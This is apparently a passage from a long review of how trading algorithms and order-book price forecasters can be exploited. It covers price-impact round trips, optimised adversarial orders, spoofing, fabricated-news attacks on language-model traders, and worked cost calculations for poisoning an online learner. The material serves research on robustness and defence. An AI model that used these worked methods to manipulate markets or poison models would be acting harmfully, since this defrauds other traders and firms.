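2. Sell the shares in m blocks of q. The price falls by only mU(q) in total, so the average sale is at about mqU(1) - mU(q)/2 above the starting price.
3. Multiply the difference between these averages by the mq shares. Before trading costs, the expected profit is about (m²q/2) × [qU(1) - U(q)].

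The term in square brackets is positive by assumption. Doubling m quadruples the profit, because the trader moves the price twice as far and does so with twice as many shares, but it only doubles the cost of the spread. A wider spread therefore makes the strategy take longer to pay off but cannot rule it out. Timber Hill's rule was an extreme case, because its price change did not depend on q.

Other departures from linearity require different trades. If blocks move the price more than in proportion to their size, the trader buys in blocks and sells in small pieces. If purchases move the price further than sales, the trader can buy and then sell in pieces of the same size.

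These strategies require the trader to know how the price responds to trades, but not to place false orders or forecast the asset's value. In Huberman and Stanzl's model, other trades and news also move the price at random, but by repeating the strategy enough times, the trader can make both the expected profit and its ratio to the profit's standard deviation arbitrarily large. Huberman and Stanzl call this quasi-arbitrage.

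Linear permanent impact alone does not protect a program, however. Suppose the toy program lowers its prices by 0.1 for every 100 shares sold, but only after filling the whole order at the posted price. The trader still sells 1,000 shares at 100.8 and earns 350 kroner, because the price falls by 1 krone only after the sale. Huberman and Stanzl prove that a program with linear permanent impact is safe if the immediate impact is at least half the permanent impact and is the same for purchases and sales. Above that minimum, the immediate impact can take many different forms. For this sale, half the permanent impact is 0.5 and the midpoint of the program's prices is 100.9, so the program should pay at most 100.4 per share.

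The result also extends to programs that adjust the price of one share after trades in another. Suppose buying one share of A raises A's price by $1 and B's by 50 cents, while buying one share of B raises only B's price, by $1. In an example by Huberman and Stanzl, a trader buys three shares of B and then eight of A, then sells the B shares and finally the A shares. The trader makes $9 on B and loses $8 on A. Such profits can be ruled out only if buying a share of A changes B's price by as much as buying a share of B changes A's.

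### When the effect of a trade fades

In many markets, the price moves partway back after a trade. Jim Gatheral, in *No-Dynamic-Arbitrage and Market Impact* (2010), modelled this for a trader who buys or sells continuously. The price at time t is

starting price + ∫ f(v_s)G(t - s) ds + random changes,

where the integral runs from time 0 to t. Here v_s is the trader's speed at time s, in shares per unit of time, and f is the impact of trading at that speed. The function G describes how the impact fades with time.

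Gatheral showed that if impact fades exponentially, losing the same proportion every second, f still has to be linear. This is because a trader can complete the round trip before much of the impact has faded. Over that time the impact is effectively permanent, so the earlier argument applies.

Nonlinear impact can be safe if it fades very quickly at first. Let f(v) be proportional to v^δ, and let G be proportional to the elapsed time raised to the power -γ, with γ between 0 and 1. A smaller δ means that trading faster adds less to the impact, and a larger γ means that the impact fades faster. Ruling out profitable round trips then requires

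δ + γ ≥ 1.

For example, if impact grows with the square root of speed (δ = 0.5), γ must be at least 0.5. Gatheral also derived a lower bound on γ of about 0.415 for markets in which impact becomes extremely large as the trader approaches a maximum speed.

A trader can exploit a market with δ + γ below 1 by buying slowly and selling fast. Slow purchases move the price more per share than a fast sale does, and the sale ends before the price has fallen back. Suppose the trader buys at a speed of 1 for nine-tenths of an hour, then sells everything in the remaining tenth at a speed of 9. With δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the formula gives an expected profit of 0.11 (in arbitrary units). With γ = 0.6, the same trades lose 1.9. These conditions are necessary to prevent exploitation but not sufficient, so some other sequence of trades could still exploit a market that satisfies them.

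### Why exploitable rules may not make anyone rich

In Huberman and Stanzl's result, only the permanent part of a trade's price impact has to be linear to rule out profitable round trips. Researchers often find that larger trades have less impact per share, but they often measure the immediate effect, so this finding does not by itself imply that profitable round trips are common. When an estimate of permanent impact is nonlinear, Huberman and Stanzl suggest that either traders have missed an opportunity or the estimate is wrong, perhaps because the true response changes over time. The theory is therefore as useful for testing models of the market as for finding profitable trades. It applies more directly to a single program like Timber Hill's, because a programmer can write a pricing rule that would not last in a competitive market.

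The most obvious omission from Huberman and Stanzl's model is traders who respond to the inflated price. Other traders' orders are random and zero on average, so nobody deliberately takes advantage of it. In the toy market, suppose others notice that the program is buying at 100.8 and sell to it five times. Its buying price drops to 100.3, and the trader who bought in ten equal pieces now loses 150 kroner instead of earning 350. This is why it mattered that the Norwegian traders chose quiet shares and acted quickly. Huberman and Stanzl's model also leaves out limit orders, which competitors could use to offer shares at lower prices than the program does.

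Risk can be just as serious a problem. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, simulated round trips of 21 trading steps in a market whose permanent impact was far from linear (δ = 0.1). At a volatility based on Microsoft shares, the best strategy they calculated from the true model earned 0.0048 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The average profit over 1,000 round trips was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At that ratio of profit to risk, a trader would need nearly 14,000 round trips before the average was likely to be two standard errors above zero.

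At the lowest volatility tested, the strategy was reliably profitable. A reinforcement learner also found profitable round trips when volatility was low enough. At high volatility, the strategy's expected profit is still positive, and a patient trader with enough capital might collect it, so Tsaknaki and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that high volatility prevents exploitation.

In the same simulations, a trader who did not know the true response estimated it from 500 large orders and then used the strategy that looked best. This trader lost money on average at all three levels of volatility. The Norwegian traders had a much easier task because they could see the program's new prices after every trade and did not need to separate a tiny effect from the noise of a busy market.

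The theory also takes the market's response as given, even when that response changes over time. Huberman and Stanzl give an example in which each share traded moves the price by 1 in the first two periods and by nothing in the third. A trader who buys q shares in each of the first two periods and sells all 2q in the third expects to earn q². Impact is linear in every period, but the trader profits because selling in the third period doesn't lower the price. So changing a pricing rule on a predictable schedule can create an opportunity for manipulation as well as remove one.

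But Timber Hill could notice its losses and rewrite the rule, which this model doesn't include. The theory gives no estimate of how long that takes. A program that learned from its losses might correct such a flaw sooner, but a manipulator could then corrupt what it learns.

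## How easily do optimised orders fool a price predictor with fixed parameters?

Spoofers and the Oslo day traders worked out by hand which orders would move a program. Someone with a copy of a forecasting model can have a computer search for such orders. The method comes from image recognition, where researchers found that tiny changes to a picture, calculated from the model itself, can make the model mislabel it. In experiments on recorded market data, it easily fools price forecasters with fixed parameters. It is much less clear whether an attacker could make money this way.

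### The Ford, General Electric and Nvidia experiment

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) ran the early reference experiment in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*. They used Nasdaq order book data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia, covering the first hour of trading on 20 days for each stock in September and October 2019. They trained on 16 of the days and tested on the other four. Each snapshot, taken every hundredth of a second, shows the ten best prices on each side of the book and the number of shares at each price.

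The models receive only one number per snapshot, the size-weighted average price:

SWA = sum of (price × shares) / total shares, over all twenty prices.

In the invented book from the first section, this average is 100.0024. An extra order to buy 1,000 shares at 99.98 lowers it to 99.996, while the midprice stays at 100.005. Extra buy orders therefore lower this input and extra sell orders raise it, the opposite of their effect on imbalance.

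For each stock, Goldblum and colleagues trained a linear model, a plain neural network with four hidden layers, and an LSTM, which processes a series step by step and retains information from earlier steps. Each model takes the last 60 seconds, or 6,000 averages, and predicts whether the average will be higher, lower or roughly unchanged ten seconds later. The researchers set the boundaries so that "roughly unchanged" covered a third of cases, so guessing would be right 33.3 per cent of the time.

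The attacker can add whole shares at any of the twenty prices but cannot change the prices. An added order has to stay in the book, as it would on a real exchange, so a simulation copies it into every later snapshot that includes its price. When any trade happens at that price, the simulation treats the attacker's order as filled and removes it.

The attack then looks for the orders a that maximise

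L(f(SWA(x + p(a))), y), subject to C(a) ≤ $100,000.

Here x is the recorded order book, p(a) represents the attacker's orders after the simulation has carried them forward, f is the model, y is the correct answer and L measures the model's error. C is the capital the attacker would need if every order executed. The search takes up to 200 steps, each in the direction that increases the error fastest, and stops early if the model gives a wrong answer or the capital runs out.

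As a comparison, Goldblum and colleagues placed random orders with a budget of more than $2 million. The table gives accuracy in per cent and changes in percentage points:

| Stock | Model | Accuracy | Random orders | Optimised orders | Average capital for optimised orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.7 | -0.3 | -18.0 | $26,808 |
| Ford | Plain network | 36.6 | -3.4 | -29.3 | $24,055 |
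| Ford | LSTM | 36.4 | -0.9 | -14.6 | $10,340 |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.4 | -1.4 | -16.9 | $34,513 |
| General Electric | Plain network | 36.9 | -3.2 | -27.0 | $23,853 |
| General Electric | LSTM | 35.7 | -2.6 | -15.1 | $12,580 |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2 | +3.3 | -5.2 | $53,805 |
| Nvidia | Plain network | 35.7 | -1.3 | -8.1 | $49,556 |
| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.1 | -1.2 | -1.6 | $5,327 |

For Ford's plain network, the random orders used more than 80 times as much capital as the optimised orders but did only about an eighth as much damage. The optimised orders added only 0.4 per cent to the shares in the book. If the twenty prices in Ford's book were one cent apart, the outermost would be about 10 cents from the middle, so adding 0.4 per cent more shares even at those prices would shift the average price by only about 0.04 cents.

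Such small shifts can matter because their effects can add up across many inputs. Suppose a linear model has 6,000 inputs whose weights all have size w, some positive and some negative. If an attacker could shift every input by a tiny amount e in the harmful direction, the total effect would be 6,000 × e × w. If the directions were random, the effects would mostly cancel, and their total would typically be about 77 × e × w (77 is roughly the square root of 6,000). An attacker can't control the inputs this finely with orders that stay in the book, but the same logic explains why a model can be robust to random noise and still be easy to fool deliberately.

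The plain network's accuracy on Ford fell to about 7 per cent, far worse than guessing. Accuracy can fall below chance because the attacker knows the correct answer and targets only the predictions that were right. The search found orders that fooled the plain network in 80 per cent of the cases it had originally got right, compared with 52 per cent for the linear model and 40 per cent for the LSTM.

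The LSTM may be less resistant than it appears. Goldblum and colleagues suspect that its gradients, which guide the search for orders that fool it, are uninformative. Orders calculated on other models support this suspicion, because they fooled the LSTM more often than any other orders did.

Nvidia was much harder to attack. Its shares cost about $180 in the period, compared with about $9 for Ford, and it had roughly a fifth of Ford's trading volume. The attacker can therefore change the average only in coarse steps, and rounding to whole shares erases the search's fine adjustments. The attacker also reaches the capital limit sooner, since $100,000 buys about 11,000 Ford shares but only about 560 of Nvidia. The protection therefore seems to come mostly from the share price rather than from the model.

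### Orders prepared in advance

Nobody could carry out that first attack in a live market. It uses the correct answer, which depends on prices ten seconds in the future, and its search chooses the first orders using data from the whole minute. The attacker also needs the victim's exact parameters. Goldblum and colleagues treat this version as a way to measure how sensitive a model is.

They then designed a universal attack, a single sequence of orders that the attacker prepares in advance and uses whatever the market does. It specifies how many shares to add, when, and how many price levels from the best price. The attacker picks a target prediction, for instance "lower", and looks for the sequence that minimises

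sum over many past minutes of [L(f(SWA(x + p(a))), target) + g × T].

T penalises adding too many shares relative to the book, and g sets the penalty's weight. The procedure also discards negative quantities, so the attacker never cancels an order during the minute.

The attacker computes the sequence on their own model and hopes that it also works on the victim's. These are the success rates for Ford on new data:

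| Victim's model | Orders built on the linear model | Orders built on the plain network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Plain network | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

These sequences added about 1 per cent to the shares in the book. The penalty made them much smaller but somewhat less effective. In one comparison, a sequence without the penalty fooled the predictor on 157 of 341 eligible inputs and added 3.8 per cent to the book, while one with the penalty fooled it on 123 and added 0.9 per cent.

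The 40 per cent success rate for the LSTM covers only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack and whose correct answer was not already the target. Since the LSTM was right only 36.4 per cent of the time, these successes make up at most 15 per cent of all inputs. The measure also excludes cases in which the orders turn one wrong forecast into the wrong forecast that the attacker wants. A manipulator trying to make a program buy would count those as successes too, so the success rate that matters in practice is unknown.

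The optimised orders follow a recognisable pattern. To make a model predict a fall, the attacker posts sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. Goldblum and colleagues first say this sequence imitates downward momentum, and later that it creates a dip and peaks that make the model expect prices to return to their average. The second explanation fits better because sell orders raise the size-weighted average. The sequence therefore leaves that average high, and a model that expects a return to normal will predict a fall.

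They also point out that in one example the optimised orders gathered at the edges of the visible book, much like a spoofer's, and conclude that an algorithm can rediscover spoofing unaided. This is less impressive than it sounds, because an order ten cents from the average shifts it about ten times as much as an order one cent away, so arithmetic alone favours the edges. If the model used a different input, the orders might gather elsewhere.

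### From a wrong forecast to a profit

The most obvious weakness of the experiment is that the models it attacked were only 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points better than guessing. Models this weak may be easier to fool than one that a firm would trust with money. Goldblum and colleagues reply that price prediction is hard, and that even profitable models typically beat simple baselines by only a few points.

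This is partly right. *Price predictability in limit order book with deep learning model* (2024) tested DeepLOB, a well-known neural network for order book data, on each day of 2022 after training it on the preceding 20 days. Its accuracy averaged 65.9 per cent, far above 36 per cent but only slightly above the 64.8 per cent that a naive forecast achieved. Accuracy depends so much on how researchers define the task that it is a poor guide to whether a model resembles those in commercial use.

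A more serious problem is that the experiment uses a recorded market. Other traders' orders and trades stay exactly as they were in 2019, whatever the attacker does. In a live market, some of those traders would react to the added orders, which could strengthen the effect or cancel it. The experiment also scores each forecast against the recorded future. The models forecast the size-weighted average, and the attacker's own orders change that average if they are still in the book ten seconds later, so some of the "wrong" forecasts might have been right in the altered market.

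Goldblum and colleagues did not simulate any trades by the victim. The untargeted attack counts every mistake equally, but a program that predicts no change instead of a rise may only miss a trade, which does not benefit the attacker. To profit, the attacker needs the program to buy or sell when they have a genuine order ready to trade with it. Goldblum and colleagues put the average cost of an attack at less than $1, because few orders executed and prices rose about as often as they fell. That figure excludes fees, and an average near zero can include large losses on individual attempts.

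Even without an attacker, accurate forecasts may not make money. Briola, Bartolucci and Aste (2025) found in *Deep limit order book forecasting* that high forecasting power does not necessarily produce usable trading signals. They propose judging a forecaster by how likely it is to predict complete transactions correctly. Nobody has yet reported the Ford attack's results by that measure, which could show the 29-point loss of accuracy to be ruinous or trivial.

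*Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) measured profits in a very simple artificial market. Forty investors place random orders around the current price, half always buying and half always selling. One market maker follows a fixed rule, raising both its prices by 10 per cent when the book holds more shares to buy than to sell, and lowering them by 10 per cent when it holds fewer.

The attacker doesn't know this rule. It trains its own logistic regression on the public order book, and this substitute model predicts the next price move correctly about 70 per cent of the time. The attacker uses the model to calculate, for each of the 20 best prices on either side, whether extra buying or extra selling would disrupt the forecast more. It then posts orders of one lot each, compared with the 16 to 19 lots typically available at the best prices. A second kind of trader posts orders the same way but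 picks the side at random.

Miot ran 5,000 simulations of each set-up, with 200 rounds of trading in each. This is how much of its usual profit the market maker kept:

| | Usual profit | With random orders | With optimised orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 177,000 | 71% | 67% |
| Median | 54,000 | 95% | 92% |

Optimised orders were consistently worse for the market maker than random ones, but only slightly, costing it about 7,000 more on average. Nearly all the damage came from having another trader post many small orders, whatever their direction. The attacker lost about 50,000 on average, while the ordinary investors' average loss shrank from 4,000 to 2,000.

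The large gap that Goldblum and colleagues found between random and optimised orders almost disappeared when Miot measured it in profit and loss. Crude execution may be part of the reason. Miot's calculation also produces changes in price and reductions in other people's orders, which no trader can make directly, so the attacker ignores the price changes and approximates the reductions by posting orders on the other side. A better attacker could presumably do more harm. But Miot shows that a perturbation that fools a model can be hard to turn into orders that earn money, and he says a profitable attacker would need more work.

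### Later tests of order book forecasters

An attacker can sometimes fool a predictor without optimising the orders. Most researchers feed an order book to a neural network as a list of the best prices that currently have orders, with the number of shares at each. Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues (2021) exploited this format in *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models*. If someone posts a single share near the top of the book, at a price that has no orders, every entry below it moves down one place and the last one drops out. In their example, four one-share orders push about half of the original entries out of the list and shift most of the others.

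They tested this on five stocks traded in Helsinki by filling empty price levels with minimum-size orders, none of which changed the midprice. DeepLOB's accuracy fell from 77.3 to 51.4 per cent when the orders were on both sides of the book, and to 63.9 per cent when they were on the buy side alone. A simpler LSTM's accuracy fell from 70.7 to 57.8 per cent.

The remedy was to give the models the number of shares at each of 41 consecutive prices around the midprice, including prices with no shares. With this format, or a version that adds up the shares from the midprice outwards, accuracy changed by no more than 0.02 points under the same attack. Before the attack, the best model was 78.8 per cent accurate, slightly better than DeepLOB. Robustness therefore did not reduce accuracy here, whereas in the Ford experiment the plain network was more accurate than the linear model but lost more accuracy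 under attack.

This near-perfect defence is weaker than it looks, because a one-share order changes the new format by only one share. Wu and colleagues did not test it against larger or optimised orders. Such limited testing is common. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, reports that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks instead of under real operating conditions.

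Linna, Baltakys and colleagues (2026) provide much newer evidence in *Repurposing Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting for Scenario-Conditioned Market Impact Modeling*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on 795 million order book messages for seven Nasdaq stocks, then fixed its parameters and tested it on data from February 2026. The model uses the last 512 messages to predict whether the average midprice over the next 100 messages will be higher, lower or similar. Its balanced accuracy was 47.2 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing.

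Researchers added artificial messages to the end of nearly 500,000 real sequences and recorded the change in the forecast, defined as the probability of a price rise minus the probability of a fall. Trades had the largest effect, about 0.13 when they took a quarter or half of the shares at the best price. Removing part of the orders at the best price shifted the forecast by about 0.04. Adding orders and then deleting them had a much weaker effect, close to zero at the second-best price.

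This works against a spoofer who cancels before the victim acts, but not one who leaves the order in place for a while, since new orders that stayed in the book did move the forecast. The network that Fabre and Challet trained behaves differently because its inputs ignore cancellations. Linna and colleagues also averaged over ordinary messages and didn't search for the most damaging ones, so the small effects they found don't contradict the Ford results.

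Their experiment also suggests that an outsider can guess how a rival's model will react. Ten copies of the network, trained from different random starting points, agreed on the direction of every non-negligible effect and ranked the effects almost identically. A real rival would probably use different data and a different design, which would make the guess less reliable. Moving a forecast also doesn't necessarily move the price. Adding the estimated effect of each message to a simple model of actual price changes raised the share of variation it explained from 3.75 to only 3.78 per cent.

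A firm might try to protect its forecaster from optimised orders by adding random disturbances during training. *StochLOB* (2026) describes a forecaster for cryptocurrency markets trained this way, with some very large disturbances. The paper acknowledges that these disturbances have no preferred direction, whereas real shocks to an order book push one way and affect several price levels together. An attacker deliberately chooses the most harmful direction, so this kind of training may offer little protection.

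*Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) attacked a neural network that simulates an order book, using handwritten strategies and reinforcement learning. It then used the weaknesses it found to build more robust versions. Every order in these attacks had a reasonable chance of executing, so a trader can exploit a model without placing orders they plan to cancel.

### Attacks that bypass the order book

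Some of the most striking success rates in this literature come from attacks that don't use order flow. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, fooled financial language models with fluent text in 93.4 per cent of attempts. Wang and Saxena (2026) fed fabricated news to language-model traders and changed their decisions 62 per cent of the time. Their paper, *Fake News, Real Crashes*, explicitly excludes spoofing and layering. Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, assume that the attacker controls the price data on its way from the broker to the victim. Changing prices by about 0.02 per cent made their models predict a rise in more than 92 per cent of cases on average, although prices rose in only half. Such an attacker can alter the data without posting orders that might be filled,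 but has to break into the feed or be a dishonest broker. A firm can also detect the tampering by comparing data from several brokers. That check would not catch a misleading order, which appears in every feed because it really is in the book.

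## What can an attacker teach an algorithm that keeps updating?

The attacks in the last three sections don't change the victim's parameters. If the victim is an online learner, an attacker can change them so that the same spoof moves the forecast more next time. To do this, the attacker must place misleading orders, and the price must then move as if those orders had been informative. The orders can cost almost nothing, but the attacker usually has to spend money to move the price.

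### Ten false observations

Take a learner that forecasts the size of the next price move instead of the probability of a rise. Its forecast is

r = wI,

where I is the imbalance and r is in ticks, the smallest steps by which the price can move (one cent here). Once the actual move y is known, the learner revises its weight:

new w = w + 0.1 × (y - wI) × I.

The weight starts at 2. If this is correct, price moves without manipulation average twice the imbalance. A spoof that increases the imbalance from 0 to 0.8 raises the forecast by 1.6 ticks.

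Now the attacker posts buy orders that raise I to 0.8, cancels them, and buys enough shares to push the price up 4 ticks before the learner records the outcome. The forecast was 1.6 ticks, so the error is 2.4 and the weight rises by 0.1 × 2.4 × 0.8 = 0.192. When the attacker repeats this, the forecast is 1.75 and the weight rises by only 0.18. The second rise is smaller because the learner updates in proportion to its forecast error, which shrinks with each repetition.

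With I = 0.8 and y = 4, the revision becomes

new w = w + 0.08 × (4 - 0.8w) = 0.936w + 0.32.

The weight stops changing at 0.32 / 0.064 = 5, where the forecast equals the 4 ticks that the attacker produces. Each false observation multiplies the remaining distance to 5 by 0.936. After n of them,

w = 5 - 3 × 0.936^n.

| False observations | Weight | Forecast in ticks when I = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
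| 1 | 2.19 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 2.84 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 3.45 | 2.76 |
| 20 | 4.20 | 3.36 |
| 50 | 4.89 | 3.91 |

After ten false observations, the same spoof shifts the forecast by 2.76 ticks instead of 1.6.

### When does the later gain cover the cost?

The attacker can create the false imbalance with orders that never trade. To create the false price move, the attacker has to buy shares, keep the price up until the learner has recorded it, and then sell the shares. If the attacker buys 1,000 shares for each push and sells them for an average of one cent less per share, each push costs €10, and ten cost €100.

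The attacker recovers this money later, by selling shares while a spoof inflates the victim's forecast. If the victim raises its buying price by the full forecast, the poisoning adds 2.76 - 1.60 = 1.16 cents per share. Ten pushes therefore pay only if the attacker goes on to sell more than about 8,600 shares. In general, poisoning pays when

extra gain per share × shares sold later > number of pushes × cost per push.

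Each push achieves less than the one before, and even the first adds only 0.15 cents per share, so pushing loses money for an attacker with fewer than about 6,500 shares to sell. With 10,000 shares, seven pushes are best, for a net gain of €19, compared with €16 for ten.

Poisoning can be more profitable for the attacker if the victim trades only when its forecast passes a threshold. Suppose the victim buys when it expects a rise of at least 2 ticks. Before the poisoning, a spoof with I = 0.8 does not make it buy. After three pushes, the same spoof produces a forecast of 2.03 ticks and the victim buys, so the attacker can attribute the entire profit from that later spoof to the €30 spent on poisoning.

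An attacker can also produce the false outcomes more cheaply. If other programs follow the imbalance too, the spoof itself will move the price part of the way, and the attacker's trades only have to move it the rest of the way. If the trades that push the price are themselves profitable, as the Oslo traders' purchases and sales were against Timber Hill, poisoning the algorithm costs nothing extra.

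An attacker can also mislead the learner without forcing a price move, by hiding part of the imbalance that causes a real one. Suppose the imbalance without the attacker's orders is 0.8, so the price will rise 1.6 ticks on average. The attacker posts sell orders that reduce the visible imbalance to 0.4, and the learner forecasts a rise of 0.8 ticks. If the price then rises 1.6 ticks, the forecast error is 0.8 and the weight increases by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.032, a sixth of the increase from the first push. But the attacker's sell orders are likely to execute when the price is about to rise, and other traders who see them may buy less, which would shrink the move.

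All these figures leave out fill risk and what the algorithm learns when the price fails to follow the later, profitable spoofs. The second omission matters for the comparison with frozen models below.

### Honest data, step size and retraining

Honest observations pull the weight back towards 2. Suppose the square of the honest imbalance averages 0.1, or a typical imbalance of about 0.3 in either direction. Each honest observation then closes 1 per cent of the gap on average. If the learner updates every second, half the extra weight disappears in 69 seconds.

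Honest data also arrive during the attack and limit how far the weight rises. With ten honest observations between pushes, ten pushes raise the weight to about 3.0 instead of 3.45, and no number of pushes raises it above 3.25. With a hundred between pushes, the ceiling is 2.29. In a busy market, the attacker would spend money on pushes that barely move the weight.

A smaller step size slows the attack down. At 0.01 instead of 0.1, the attacker needs 103 pushes to reach 3.45, while at 0.5 two are enough. It is tempting to conclude that slow learners are safe, but they also forget slowly. At a step size of 0.01, the extra weight takes almost 700 honest observations to halve. If the mix of false and honest data stays the same for long enough, the step size hardly affects where the weight ends up. It settles near an average of 5 and 2 in which every observation counts in proportion to its squared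 imbalance. One false observation for every ten honest ones gives

(0.64 × 5 + 10 × 0.1 × 2) / (0.64 + 10 × 0.1) = 3.17.

A false observation counts for more than six honest ones here because the attacker chose such a lopsided book.

The same average applies to a model that is retrained periodically. Suppose the firm refits the weight w every night by least squares, the standard method of fitting a line, on that day's 30,600 one-second observations. Adding ten false observations raises w from 2 to 2.006. Raising it to 3.45 takes about 4,500 false observations, which would cost €45,000 at €10 each. The attacker has to wait until the next day to benefit, but the firm then trades with the corrupted weight all day, whatever honest data arrive. Even so, the attacker would have to sell nearly 4 million shares that day to break even.

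So retraining at intervals makes this attack slower and much more expensive, but it doesn't rule out poisoning. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) shows that an attacker can make a learner adopt a chosen way of acting by altering only the rewards recorded in a fixed training dataset. That attack requires editing the records directly, which a trader can't do.

### What research outside finance has found

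Computer scientists have studied online data poisoning in general for some years. None of the experiments in this part used trading data, and in all of them the attacker could replace or alter the learner's data directly. They help explain how learners respond to false data, but they did not test whether a trader could afford to supply it.

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied where in a stream of data an attacker does the most harm. They attacked linear classifiers that updated after every example, such as ones that told handwritten 1s from 7s or spam from other email. The attacker knew all 400 examples in each stream in advance and could alter a limited number of them.

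The best examples to change depended on the attacker's goal. If only the final model mattered, the best attacks on learners with a constant or slowly shrinking step size changed examples near the end of the stream. If the attacker wanted errors throughout, early examples mattered more, though on some datasets it was better to spread the changes out. The paper's example of this second case is a financial tool that keeps predicting stock price changes. Damaging the final model was easier than causing errors throughout. Learners whose step size shrank rapidly were the most vulnerable, probably because the first few examples largely determined their weights.

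The first case is the relevant one for a trader preparing for one large sale, who cares about the model only at a single moment. The attacker in the toy market should likewise push just before the sale, before honest data gradually undo the effect. The finding about shrinking step sizes probably matters less here, since a firm that wants its model to follow a changing market gains little from one that soon stops learning.

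No trader knows the future data stream, but this turns out to be a small handicap. The attacker that Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied sees each data point only when it arrives. It may alter the point before the learner receives it, and at every step it pays

(a constant × the model's distance from the attacker's target) + size of the alteration.

Keeping the total low is a problem of optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system when each intervention carries a penalty. One of their attackers simulates the future from past data, plans a series of alterations, carries out the first and then plans again. Another uses reinforcement learning to learn a strategy in advance.

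In the simplest test, the data fell into two clusters centred on -1 and 1. The learner's estimates of the two centres started at -2 and 2, and the attacker wanted to move them to -3 and 3, the opposite of where honest data would take them. These were the attacker's total costs over 500 steps, with later costs counting for less:

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 3,643 |
| Minimises the cost of each step separately | 3,372 |
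| Plans ahead and replans at every step | 1,265 |
| Uses a strategy learned in advance | 1,267 |
| Knows all future data | 1,256 |

The attackers that planned ahead made large alterations at first, then small ones to hold the estimates in place. The attacker that considered one step at a time never made large enough alterations to reach that stage. Tests on ten combinations of real data and learner gave similar results. In several of them, the planners' costs during the first 50 of 300 steps rose above those of an attacker that did nothing, and the benefit came only afterwards.

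The toy attack follows the same pattern, with the attacker losing money on the pushes and earning it back on the later sales. A firm that looks for manipulation by checking who profits from each burst of trading would see the poisoner losing money. Some of these tests also resemble the trick of hiding a real imbalance, because the attacker changed only the inputs, not the outcomes.

### How accuracy depends on the strength of the attack

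Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, worked out what happens to a learner as the attacks on it get stronger. A fixed rule, which they call the teacher, supplies the correct answers. The attacker shifts each answer part of the way towards the one its own false rule would give. A number C sets the penalty on large shifts, so a low C means a strong attack.

For a linear learner that updates on very large batches, they proved that the best attack leaves the learner a fraction

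d = 1 / (C + 1)

of the way from the correct rule to the false one. Suppose the attacker wants the learner to give the opposite of every correct answer. The false rule then has the same weights with their signs reversed, and the learner ends up with 1 - 2d times the correct weights. At C = 1.5, d is 0.4 and the weights are a fifth of their proper size, but every sign is still right. If the task is only to say yes or no, the learner is still 100 per cent accurate. At C = 0.8, d is 0.56, the signs have flipped, and accuracy is zero. The weights change smoothly as the attack gets stronger, while accuracy collapses all at once at C = 1.

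The effect on a trading program would depend on how it uses its forecast. A program that trades only on the predicted direction could appear to work normally until it suddenly traded the wrong way. One that sizes its orders by the forecast would get worse gradually, giving the firm more warning.

Small batches help the attacker. For an attacker that chooses one shift for a whole batch and looks a single step ahead, Margiotta and colleagues found that

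d = 1 / (C × P / (P + 2) + 1),

where P is the number of examples in the batch. At C = 1, the learner ends up 75 per cent of the way to the false rule if it updates after every example, 55 per cent with batches of ten, and 50 per cent with very large ones. The attacker can tailor each shift to a single example but not to a crowd of them. If it can shift every example in a batch separately, large batches no longer protect the learner.

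Honest data help the learner a great deal. When the attacker affects only a tenth of each large batch and doesn't adjust for this, its costs are effectively ten times higher. At C = 1, the learner then moves only 9 per cent of the way.

In experiments with image classifiers, including neural networks that distinguished cats from dogs, accuracy also collapsed once attacks exceeded a critical strength. The one-step attackers did nearly as well as attackers that knew the future, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. The results probably differ because Margiotta and colleagues tuned how heavily their attackers weighed the effect on the next step. In the theoretical analysis, that weight reflects how long a change in the model lasts. An attacker apparently doesn't need an elaborate plan if it weighs the lasting effect of each change correctly.

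Margiotta and colleagues make two assumptions that fit markets badly. They treat data points as independent, but order books a second apart are very similar. They also chose to alter the answers the algorithm learns from instead of the inputs, partly because this takes less computation. In trading, the answer is the later price, which is more expensive to fake than the inputs.

### Limits on what a poisoner can achieve

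In later work, *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) compute an upper limit on the long-run damage an attacker can do with any strategy. They assume that each data point is false with a fixed probability, and that the attacker sees everything the learner does and chooses the false points freely within a permitted range.

Their simplest learner estimates an average. After each observation z, it revises its estimate m to

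new m = (1 - s)m + sz,

where s is the step size. As in the toy model, every update closes a fixed share of a gap. If 2 per cent of observations are false and all lie 10 units above the true average, the estimate settles on average 0.2 units too high, whatever the step size. A smaller step only makes it take longer to get there.

In tests on linear classifiers with 1 to 5 per cent false data, three kinds of attack all did less damage than the computed limit allows. A firm could choose its step size and other settings to lower that limit. But the limit is valid only if the firm knows roughly what share of its data is false and how extreme the false data can be, and nobody publishes such figures for order flow.

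### Has anyone done this with orders alone?

No published experiment appears to show an attacker poisoning a trading model that keeps learning through orders and trades alone. The order-based attacks by Goldblum and colleagues and by Miot misled algorithms whose parameters or rules stayed fixed.

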